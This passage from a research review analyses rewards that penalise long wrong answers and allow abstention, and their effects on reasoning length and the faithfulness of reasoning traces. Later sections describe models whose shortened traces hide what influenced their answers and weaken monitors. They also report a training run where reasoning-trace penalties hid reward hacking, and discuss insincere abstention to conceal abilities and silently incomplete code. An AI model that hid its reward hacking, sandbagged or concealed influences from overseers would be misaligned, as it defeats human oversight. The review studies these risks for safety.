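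*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that training in one mode can move the boundary between the two. A penalty on the trace alone would therefore strengthen an existing tendency. It seems safer to count both parts, or to limit each separately. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) sets separate limits when the model is in use. The software ends the trace at its limit and reserves a fixed number of tokens for the solution, which is often correct even when the trace is cut short.

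### When does more thinking pay?

Suppose the model is going to answer, and its chance of being right, p, changes with the length of its response. If only wrong answers lose points for length, the expected reward is again

p − (1 − p)(λ + βℓ)

More thinking has two effects on this. It raises p at some rate p′ per unit of length, and each gain in p is worth 1 + λ + βℓ, the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. It also raises the penalty at rate β, which the model pays with probability 1 − p. More thinking therefore pays when

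p′ > β(1 − p) / (1 + λ + βℓ)

If every response loses βℓ, whether right or wrong, the expected reward is p − λ(1 − p) − βℓ, and more thinking pays when

p′ > β / (1 + λ)

The table shows the required gains at half the maximum length, with λ = 0.25 and β = 1. Gains are in percentage points per 410 extra tokens, a tenth of the maximum.

| Current chance of being right | Only wrong answers lose points for length | Every response loses points for length |
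|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 8.0 |

When only wrong answers are penalised for length, extra thinking must improve the model's chance of being right nine times as much when that chance is 10% as when it is 90% to be worthwhile. The penalty therefore discourages thinking most on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Penalising every response for length discourages thinking more strongly at every level of confidence, but no more on hard questions than on easy ones.

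*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tries to measure the sign of p′ directly. It compares the accuracy of short and long reasoning on each question. Every response to that question then loses ℓ points if short reasoning does better, or gains ℓ points if long reasoning does better. The paper calls correctness the principal term, but the formula gives length equal weight. On a question where long reasoning helps, a wrong answer of maximum length scores 1, as much as a very short correct one. A smaller weight on length would avoid this.

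### Free and charged abstention

At half the maximum length, the answering threshold in this example is 43%. A model with 10% or 30% confidence would therefore abstain if it could, and whether it should think further depends on the reward for abstaining later.

Consider a question on which the model can abstain at once or think until ℓ = 0.75, about 3,070 tokens. Thinking has a 30% chance of producing a solution that is 95% likely to be right. Otherwise the model is left with a guess that has a 5% chance. A wrong answer at that length loses 1 point. If abstaining earns 0 at any length, the model should answer only when it finds the solution, which gives an expected reward of

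0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 1) = 0.27

Thinking is clearly worthwhile. In the other 70% of cases, the model writes 3,070 tokens, says "I don't know" and loses nothing. Thinking would still be worthwhile if the chance of finding the solution were 1%, so the reward gives the model no reason to stop a nearly hopeless attempt early. Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation has the same problem because it gives an abstention 0 points whatever the length of its trace, up to the limit of 4,096 tokens.

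Even when abstaining carries no penalty, a longer reasoning trace raises the confidence a model needs to answer. A model that is 45% sure should answer if its response is short but abstain at ℓ = 0.75, where the threshold is 50%. This is odd, because the model has already generated the tokens and the user would receive the same answer with the same chance of being right. Counting only the answer's length would avoid the problem.

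Now suppose an abstention loses βℓ as well. Thinking about the same question has an expected reward of

0.27 − 0.7 × 0.75 = −0.255

An immediate "I don't know" at ℓ = 0.05 scores −0.05, so the model should give up at once. Thinking would be better only if the chance of finding the solution were above 42%. If abstentions lost points at half the rate, thinking would be slightly better than giving up.

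Penalising abstentions for length also makes guessing more attractive after a long trace. If correct answers lose nothing for length, the threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ + βℓ), which falls as the response gets longer. At ℓ = 0.75 it is 12.5%, compared with 50% when abstentions have no length penalty. A model that has thought for a long time without success should then often guess, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Applying the same length penalty to correct answers keeps the threshold at 20% for every length, because all three outcomes lose the same amount.

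The general length penalty that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested applies to abstentions and correct answers alike. It shortened reasoning on answerable questions from 1,055 tokens to 275, almost as sharply as on unanswerable ones, which fits the prediction that models would stop early everywhere. It also weakened the models' response to a prompt that called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning. On unanswerable questions, that prompt added 103 tokens on average, compared with 293 before training. It added 354 for models penalised only for the reasoning that came after they had noticed missing information. The general penalty therefore seems to have made models less able to think longer when asked.

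### Quitting in the middle of a trace

A model could also save computation by stopping as soon as its reasoning looks unpromising. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain at any token. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns a fixed amount a. This is the ternary reward on a different scale, with a = λ/(1 + λ). The model abstains as soon as the probability that its finished answer will be correct, given the text so far, falls below a.

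To estimate that chance, they leave the language model unchanged and train a small network that reads the model's internal state at each token and predicts whether the finished response will be correct. The network learns from complete responses marked correct or incorrect, so nobody has to label where a response went wrong.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, the rule earns at least as much as always answering, or as deciding from the question alone. But it can do worse than deciding at a fixed later point if unpromising traces sometimes recover. In the previous example, the model's overall chance of being right is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 32%. At a = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, the model abstains immediately under the rule and earns 0.5. Thinking to the end and abstaining only if no solution appears would earn 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.635. Waiting doesn't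 lower the reward, because an abstention earns the same however late it comes. The reason to quit early is to save computation, which the reward doesn't count.

The rule worked well when Davidov and colleagues tested it on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B against methods that decide whether to abstain from the question alone or after a fixed number of tokens. The table shows each method's accuracy on the olympiad problems it answered when it abstained on 90% of the set.

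| Model | Answering everything | Best competing method | Quitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Per hundred problems, Phi-3-mini went from 16 correct answers and 84 wrong ones to about 6 correct and 4 wrong. It lost most of its correct answers, but its score at λ = 1 rose from −68 to about +3. On school mathematics, both models already answered 87% to 88% of problems correctly. Their accuracy on the problems they answered reached 92% when they abstained on a tenth of the problems and 99% when they abstained on nine tenths.

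Deciding from the question alone saves the most computation, because the model writes nothing before it abstains. The quitting rule kept 63% to 86% of that saving when it abstained on 10% of questions, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. Even at the 10% rate, it quit in the first half of the response on average. The small network still beat the competing methods on problems from the dataset it had not trained on.

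*Re²* (2026) offers a reason why early quitting works. It cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had models continue from there. Most models were already significantly less accurate when continuing from the first 20%, and their accuracy fell further as they were given more of the wrong response. Much of a long wrong response may therefore come after the point where the model could easily have recovered.

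Length is a less reliable warning of a wrong answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH500 into ten groups by length. Longer responses were less accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest group, only a few points below its best. A penalty on long wrong traces would push both kinds of model to write less, even though a long trace is a warning sign in only one of them. The quitting rule avoids this problem because it uses the estimated chance of success. It also saves computation without training the model to be brief, so a developer could combine it with a fixed penalty for errors and no penalty for abstaining. But the models in these experiments write fairly short solutions, and it isn't clear that the estimates would be as good over tens of thousands of tokens.

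### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

A length penalty can improve accuracy if the model was thinking for too long. The ICML 2026 paper *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested this on three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, trained with length penalties of different strengths. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared in code generation. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, since it did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

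The researchers sampled many responses to each problem and found the most common answer. As responses grew longer, that answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of individual responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. The longest responses were less accurate because they differed from the most common answer more often. Long reasoning can therefore improve accuracy when someone samples many responses and takes a vote, but reduce it when they sample only one.

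A penalty on wrong traces punishes some long wrong responses to problems that the model usually gets right. Shortening these responses might make them more consistent. Disagreement among samples would then be a better reason to abstain than the length of any one sample.

The peak also limits how strong the penalty should be. At the peak p′ is zero, so both conditions for further thinking fail, and any positive β makes it optimal to stop sooner. A small β would stop the model just before the peak, losing little accuracy, while a large β could stop it much earlier. This is only a rough guide, because p′ describes the continuation of a single response, whereas each point on the curves in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* is a separately trained model.

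The penalty behind the 24.7% result works very differently on hard questions from the proposed reward. It penalises every response for length, but multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on that question (or by one over the group size, if that is larger). With length as a fraction of the maximum, more thinking raises the expected reward when p′ > βp. The required gain is therefore nine times as large at a 90% success rate as at 10%, the reverse of the pattern when only wrong answers lose points. The study doesn't show that this direction is better, because penalties on correct answers alone produced similar peaks in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It does show that a length penalty can work while leaving the model room to think about hard questions.

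### Charging only for tokens after the first correct answer

Rakotonirina and colleagues penalise only the tokens that come after the model first writes the correct answer. The penalty is those tokens' share of the whole response. If a correct response of 10,000 tokens first reaches the right answer at token 4,000, it loses 0.6 points. A response loses nothing for length if its final answer is wrong, or if it starts with a wrong answer and stops as soon as it has corrected it.

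They first fine-tuned each model on short correct responses or on responses without the summary, then applied this penalty in reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions for the version without the summary.

| Model | Before training (accuracy / tokens) | After training (accuracy / tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% / 8,298 | 68.7% / 5,918 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% / 7,294 | 72.2% / 4,372 |

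The penalty seems to account for most of the shortening in the smaller model. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage scored 68.8% and used 6,303 tokens, while fine-tuning alone scored 70.1% and used 7,475. On one competition problem, the original model checked its work seven times after first reaching the correct answer, 116, and the trained model didn't check it at all.

Wrong responses became shorter too, as they did under the length limit in *DLER*, although the reward never charged them for length.

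The method discourages checking mainly when it is least useful. If the model's first answer has a chance p of being right, further checking is penalised with a probability of roughly p, so the expected penalty is highest when the answer probably needs no correction. Under the proposed reward, it is highest when the answer is probably wrong, unless the check leads the model to abstain. Still, Rakotonirina and colleagues observed that models checked their answers by a different method less often after training, and such checks may be what leads a model to say "I don't know" when it should. A model could also avoid the penalty by delaying when it first states the answer.

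A wrong trace often contains no correct answer, so a penalty on wasted tokens in wrong traces would have to start counting from somewhere else. For questions with missing information, Tsvilodub and colleagues start from the first sentence in which the model identifies the gap. A model could lower that penalty by identifying the gap later instead of stopping sooner, but in their experiments that sentence stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. For questions that are too hard, the estimates from Davidov and colleagues could mark the point where success became unlikely, and the penalty could count only the tokens after it. Neither study tests this, and training a model against such an estimate might teach it to hide signs of doubt.

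## What harm can rewarding brevity or abstention do?

Training a model to be brief in mathematics can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. It can also remove parts of the reasoning trace that people read to find out why the model gave an answer. Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from length penalties without abstention, and only a little comes from penalties on wrong answers.

### Skipped steps and missing code

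In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of a length penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems, using a reward from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. A correct answer earns

1 − α × σ(z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem. The function σ rises from 0 for very short responses to 1 for very long ones and is 0.5 at the average. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, so the length penalty applies only to correct answers, unlike the βℓ term in the proposed reward, which applies only to wrong ones.

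The researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, it answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts, usually after going through the text word by word. After training at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. The model chose this method at the start of its trace, so training had both shortened its wording and changed its approach. When asked to work step by step, it checked word by word again.

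The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this is a single text. The comparison is also with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the length penalty's effect from that of the rest of the training.

A second test asked the model to turn one method of a program into a standalone function and return the full, working code. On two of these tasks, the most heavily compressed model did much worse than the original. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the program up to where the old method had been, but often stopped there, leaving out the rest of the code, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the program so that a later method did need a change, performance recovered fully.

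This seems more serious than the researchers suggest. They see it as a mild form of laziness, since the model made every change that mattered, but the user asked for the complete program, and anyone who replaced the old file with the model's answer would lose working code. A language model that read the traces could not predict which answers would be incomplete, because the traces contained no mention of the omission.

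On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, three models also refused without explanation more often after training with the penalty, and gave fewer refusals with reasons. Judging from the published significance figures, unexplained refusals rose by about 3, 5 and 8 percentage points. Compliance rates changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

Ordinary chat showed no such change. A language model compared Qwen3-4B's answers to 100 real user requests after training with and without the penalty, and found similar rates of confident hallucination, confusion, rudeness, and answers with too much or too little information. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 100 requests, a change of several percentage points could easily go undetected. The study also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

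### Two ways to measure faithfulness

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reveals what caused the answer. A common test is to ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch. The test measures faithfulness as the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

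The two researchers found that faithfulness rose with the strength of the length penalty in Qwen3-4B and in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They report that Arora and Zanette found the opposite, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to what counts as acknowledging the hint. By their account, Arora and Zanette's test searched the trace for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The two researchers instead used a language model to judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

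| What the trace does before the model answers A | Keyword test | Dependence test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the professor's view as a reason for choosing A | Faithful | Faithful |
| Mentions the professor's view, then resolves to reason independently | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Never mentions the professor | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose it gives 100 switched answers before training and 100 after. Before training, 60 of the traces mention the hint, and 20 of those openly rely on it. After training, 50 mention it, and 30 of those openly rely on it. Faithfulness has then fallen from 60% to 50% on the first test, which counts mentions, and risen from 20% to 30% on the second, which counts open reliance.

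The researchers also tested Arora and Zanette's own trained models. When they counted mentions of the hint, they nearly reproduced the original results for all but one version. When they counted dependence on the hint, faithfulness rose with the penalty. This is good evidence that the choice of test matters. But the results also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so neither test gives a very stable number.

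The penalised model wrote more short traces, which were already more faithful, but at the strongest penalty this shift left about 59% of the rise in faithfulness unexplained. The researchers estimated the shift's effect by combining the original model's faithfulness at each length with the penalised model's mix of lengths. The penalised model was also more likely to admit using the hint when asked directly. The researchers did not find a convincing reason for either result.

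### Other tests of what a trace reveals

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured faithfulness by prediction instead. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) Other language models saw the tested model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to a similar one, first without its reasoning trace and then with it. The score is

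(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 33%, because the trace removed a third of the errors.

They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, one of three target lengths stated in the prompt, and the *Kimi k1.5* reward, which deducts points for long wrong answers. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training.

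The results for the *Kimi k1.5* reward are the most relevant to the proposed one, and they are mixed. In Qwen3-4B, the *Kimi k1.5* reward shortened the trace by 75% and faithfulness fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. In Qwen3-8B, it shortened the trace by 65% and faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The reward combined a penalty on wrong answers with a bonus for short correct ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

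Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, which makes them hard to predict even when the trace is accurate. One model originally based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level. After training with a medium length target, its traces still listed glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its consistency on this task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%.

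Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that reads only the trace could detect when something in the prompt had changed the answer. The monitor still detected answers that a model had adapted to the user's views when traces were up to 70% shorter. It did worse on medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. At the shortest length target, its score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect detection.

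The traces obscured the remark's influence in two ways. In Qwen3-8B, the share of affected answers whose traces seemed unaffected by the remark rose from 6% to 40%. In Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which the trace mentioned the remark as confirmation of the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Those Qwen3-4B traces would pass a keyword test for faithfulness but fail a dependence test.

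The choice of test therefore probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Traces became less transparent about dependence in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' heavily compressed models, but more transparent in the two researchers' experiments. The training rewards and the kinds of hint also differed, and either could have caused the difference.

According to the news site Neuronfeed, a July 2026 paper found that two Qwen3 models trained to write shorter reasoning traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, while the hints influenced their answers almost as much as before. The researchers also randomly deleted sentences from full traces until they were equally short. These cut-down traces mentioned the hints far more often than the trained models' traces did, so lack of space was not the only reason for the drop.

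### Text that overseers read but the model may not need

A reward for correct answers doesn't favour explaining where an answer came from. If acknowledging a hint takes 30 tokens and does nothing for accuracy, a length penalty rewards leaving it out. Under the proposed reward, the omission would gain only about 0.007 points at β = 1 with a 4,096-token limit, and only when the answer is wrong. But that is when an overseer most needs to know what misled the model. GRPO's normalisation can also magnify such small differences when every answer in a group is wrong.

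A trace can also contain text that never influenced the answer. Reinforcement learning makes all the text in a high-scoring response more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. Some safety researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule. When researchers prevented it from writing a trace, it still gave mostly the same answers, so the trace had become largely unnecessary.

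A length penalty would probably remove such text. That saves tokens and may prevent an overseer from mistaking a leftover habit for an explanation. But the leftover text can also show how the model used to reason earlier in training. In the loan experiment, a strong enough penalty might eventually remove every trace of that earlier reasoning.

A model under pressure to be brief could also pack its reasoning into wording that people can't follow. If it learns to choose every word carefully, it might also learn to choose words that don't arouse suspicion. However, a long trace has more room for hidden messages, since each word would need to carry less of the message. These arguments are speculative, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which penalising the number of words led models to reason in Chinese. This presumably lowered the count because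 Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

### A penalty on what the trace says

Google reported a related case in which the penalty concerned the content of a model's written reasoning, not its length. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to that reasoning.

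According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces over the run, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

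The run was small and did not produce a production model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A length penalty is less direct, because it penalises an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length. The model can shorten its reasoning by dropping repetition first, which may explain why monitoring often still works after moderate shortening. The risk to monitoring should grow once little repetition is left.

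### Short falsehoods are cheaper than explained ones

The remaining problems follow from the form of the proposed reward and are mostly inferences.

Suppose a model can give a wrong answer in 20 tokens, or in 400 with an explanation. If the reasoning trace isn't counted, then with λ = 0.25, β = 1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the bare answer loses 0.255 points and the explained one loses 0.348. If readers catch half of the explained errors and none of the bare ones, the explained errors do half as much harm but lose 36% more points.

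The incentive to leave out an explanation is also strongest when a reader most needs one. Including it lowers the model's average score by 0.009 points when its answer is 90% likely to be right, and by 0.065 points when its answer is 30% likely to be right.

Explanations don't always help, though. In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' examples, a compressed model argued on clinical grounds for the wrong drug without acknowledging the misleading remark that had led it to that choice. A reader might trust that answer more than one with no explanation. Leaving the first few hundred tokens of the answer out of ℓ would remove the incentive to drop a short explanation while still penalising very long wrong answers.

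### When the checker is wrong

If the checker rejects a correct answer, the model loses λ + βℓ instead of gaining a point. The longest rejected answer loses the most, although it may contain the most careful work.

Suppose the checker rejects a share e of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has a probability p(1 − e) of earning the point, so the answering threshold is

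p > (λ + βℓ) / ((1 + λ + βℓ)(1 − e))

The table uses λ = 1 and β = 2.

| Correct answers rejected | Very short answer | Half the maximum length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 10% | 56% | 74% | 83% |
| 20% | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| 30% | 71% | 95% | Never worth answering |

If the checker rejects 30% of correct answers, the model should abstain rather than give an answer of maximum length, even if it is certain to be right. The table probably understates the problem, because a checker may reject long answers more often, for example if it fails to find the final result.

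GRPO can also penalise the longest rejected answer in a group most heavily. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, but the checker rejects two of them, one at ℓ = 0.1 and one at ℓ = 0.9. Their advantages are −0.44 and −1.43, whereas under a fixed penalty both would be −1. If the checker rejects only one of the four, that answer's length does not affect the advantages, because normalisation cancels it.

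Wei and colleagues' model abstained on almost everything under a strict rule-based check. Their penalty was fixed, however, so their result doesn't test whether a length term makes the problem worse in practice, and that remains untested. Checking a sample of the longest rejected answers by hand before training would show how serious the problem is likely to be.

### Hard problems need long failed attempts

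A model often has to make long, failed attempts before it learns to solve a hard problem. Before training on logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model reached the 4,096-token limit on 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. An extra penalty for long failures would have fallen mostly on the hard puzzles.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends using response length as a practical sign of failure, because longer responses were more often wrong even when they finished well short of the limit. This can help in deciding which finished answers to trust, but penalising long attempts in training may stop the model from learning to make them succeed.

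If a model solves a problem in 5% of long attempts and never in short ones, 16 long attempts give it a 56% chance of at least one success. If the penalty leads the model to make only eight long attempts and abstain in the other eight, the chance falls to 34%. Abstaining is the right choice under the reward at the model's current ability, since a 5% chance is far below the threshold, but the reward doesn't include the value of what the model might learn from a success.

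Results from other length penalties fit this concern, though they don't test it directly. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, deducting 0.005 points per token from every response, right or wrong. After 50 steps, average response length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The paper describes the damage as uniform across question sets, but the model lost a larger share of its correct answers on the harder ones, with losses of 47% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, and 14% on an easy arithmetic set. The penalty was severe, however, deducting 0.39 points from a 78-token answer.

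Applying the penalty only to correct answers produced the opposite pattern in Arora and Zanette's experiments. The table shows accuracy and average token count for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, with the figures for each trained version averaged over three training runs.

| Question set | Before training | No length penalty | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.0% / 1,547 | 92.6% / 1,271 | 83.6% / 133 |
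| MATH500 | 93.2% / 4,086 | 92.7% / 3,416 | 84.4% / 1,678 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.3% / 12,837 | 54.1% / 11,800 | 49.9% / 8,798 |

The strongest length penalty cut tokens by 90% on GSM8K, the easiest set, and by 25% on AIME, the hardest, compared with training without a penalty. Accuracy fell by 9 points on GSM8K and by 4 on AIME. Arora and Zanette attribute the larger cut on GSM8K to models wasting relatively more tokens on easy problems. The shortest of eight responses was typically 44% below the average length on GSM8K and 26% below it on AIME.

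The proposed reward would penalise length mostly on hard questions, because only wrong answers lose points for length. Some experiments suggest that training on relatively easy problems helps avoid length collapse, because more responses then earn a positive reward. But such training also gives the model less practice on the problems where long attempts matter most.

### Saying "I don't know" without meaning it

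An abstention is insincere if the model could have given a good answer. "I don't know" earns 0 whether it is true or false, so the reward doesn't directly separate sincere abstentions from insincere ones. But it usually discourages insincere ones, because answering earns more on average when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

The length term can make abstaining the higher-scoring choice on a task the model would probably complete. Suppose a task requires a long answer, at ℓ = 0.9, and the model has a 70% chance of success. Under a fixed penalty of 1, attempting it scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.40 points on average. With λ = 1 and β = 2, it scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.8, or −0.14, so the model should abstain. Saying "I don't know" would then be misleading, because the model would be abstaining to avoid the large penalty for a long failure. The user might have preferred an attempt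 with a warning about the 30% risk.

Zhang and colleagues' search agents and Che and colleagues' model learned to abstain on tasks they could do, but their rewards had no length term. Ordinary training dynamics can explain both cases, so neither shows intent to deceive. The unfinished refactoring answers are another kind of giving up, in which the model does part of the task without reporting that the rest is missing. By inference, an agent on a long task would also give up under the proposed reward, abandoning the work early and describing it as impossible.

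More seriously, a model could abstain to conceal an ability, for example during a test for dangerous capabilities. The proposed reward doesn't create a motive for this. But if a model acquired one in some other way, the concealment would be harder to notice because training had made "I don't know" a normal response, and a short trace would give investigators less evidence.

Developers can look for insincere abstentions by forcing the model to answer a sample of the questions it declined and comparing its accuracy with the answering threshold. Accuracy above the threshold would show that the model had been withholding good answers. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a model deliberately hiding an ability could also get the forced answers wrong.

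## Can false content be penalised instead of length?

A length penalty uses the number of tokens in a wrong answer as a stand-in for the harm it does, but a short answer can contain more false statements than a long one. Suppose one answer makes 15 claims in 300 words and one claim is false, while another makes 5 claims in 100 words and four are false. A strict grader counts both answers as wrong. The table gives their scores under four rules. The first rule uses λ = 0.25, β = 1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, assuming four tokens for every three words.

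| Rule | 300 words, 1 false claim | 100 words, 4 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Length-scaled penalty | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Lose 0.1 points per false claim | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Share of claims that are true | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the length-scaled penalty, the answer with four false claims scores higher than the other, and a larger β widens the gap. In a group of these two answers, GRPO would make the worse one more likely. Scoring answers by their number of false claims, or by their share of true ones, ranks them correctly but requires a way to identify which claims are false.

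### Checking claims one at a time

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model as the checker. The checker splits a long response into sentences and compares each with a reference text. A sentence that makes a factual claim passes only if the checker can quote a passage that clearly supports it. For some training questions, the prompt also includes the reference text, while for others the model being trained has to answer from memory.

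The reward for a long answer is

claim score − 0.2 × formatting penalty − 0.2 × thinness penalty

The claim score is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. The thinness penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 1 for one that gives only the minimum. On short questions, a correct answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0.1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 10%.

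On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training reduced Qwen3-4B's share of wrong answers from 65.9% to 28.9%, while correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and correct ones from 2.7% to 1.8%. Before training, the model was right in only about 4% of its attempts on SimpleQA, so abstaining was usually the better choice even at this low threshold.

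However, whether the model abstained depended on the prompt. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know", but the test prompts did not. The model then identified none of the unanswerable questions.

They also tried checking every claim in the reasoning trace. This took a lot of compute and worsened results on LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, perhaps because the checker treated tentative steps as false claims even when the model later corrected them. The figures here come from a version that checked a short summary of the reasoning instead.

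### Why long answers shrink

Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that passed shows what training removed from Qwen3-4B's long answers.

| Question set | Supported / unsupported claims before | Supported / unsupported claims after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 7.1 / 1.4 | 3.9 / 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 / 2.3 | 14.3 / 0.4 |
| FActScore (biographies from memory) | 4.8 / 11.8 | 6.1 / 1.9 |

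The biographies improved on both counts, though the trained model also declined to write roughly 30% of them. On the other two sets, the model dropped about three supported claims for every unsupported one. Some of those supported claims may have been unnecessary, but dropping them is a large loss if readers wanted the detail.

The reward encourages such caution. If the rest of an answer is certain to pass, adding a claim with a 90% chance of passing lowers the expected claim score by 0.1. Moving up a whole level on the thinness scale gains only 0.1, so adding the claim at best breaks even.

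Wang and colleagues compared the thinness penalty with two other ways to keep answers informative. The first gave a point when a judge found the response more informative than the original model's, but this did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the new, shorter answers because the old ones contained so many fabrications. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original response. It made answers more detailed late in training but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form sets, which is unsurprising because it rewarded false claims as well as true ones.

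A follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rewards particular content instead. For each question, two language models write checklists of required and optional points that a good answer should cover, and a third merges them. The reward gives 0.5 points if every factual sentence has support, up to 0.4 for covering the checklist, and 0.1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

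| Reward | Responses with no unsupported claims | Checklist coverage | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both measures, but most of the gain in support was lost. Rewarding support alone in a distilled 8-billion-parameter model sharply shortened its responses within a few training steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers. A reward for truthfulness can therefore cause something close to length collapse even when it has no length term.

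Another option is to reward each true claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives every correct claim 1 − ε points and every wrong one −ε, so including a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being right exceeds ε. This is the ternary reward applied to single claims, where omitting a claim replaces abstaining and λ = ε/(1 − ε). The fixed deduction of ε works like a length term that counts claims instead of tokens. But it doesn't stop a model from adding obvious truths, since each one still gains 0.7 points when ε = 0.3.

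### One score for the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, score each response as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, starts with up to ten web pages for each training prompt. A search tool picks the passages most relevant to the response, and a language model checks the response against them. The response scores 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1.

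This reward has no length term, but longer answers still carry more risk. If each of n claims independently has probability r of not being contradicted, the expected reward is rⁿ.

| Chance that each claim passes | 5 claims | 15 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
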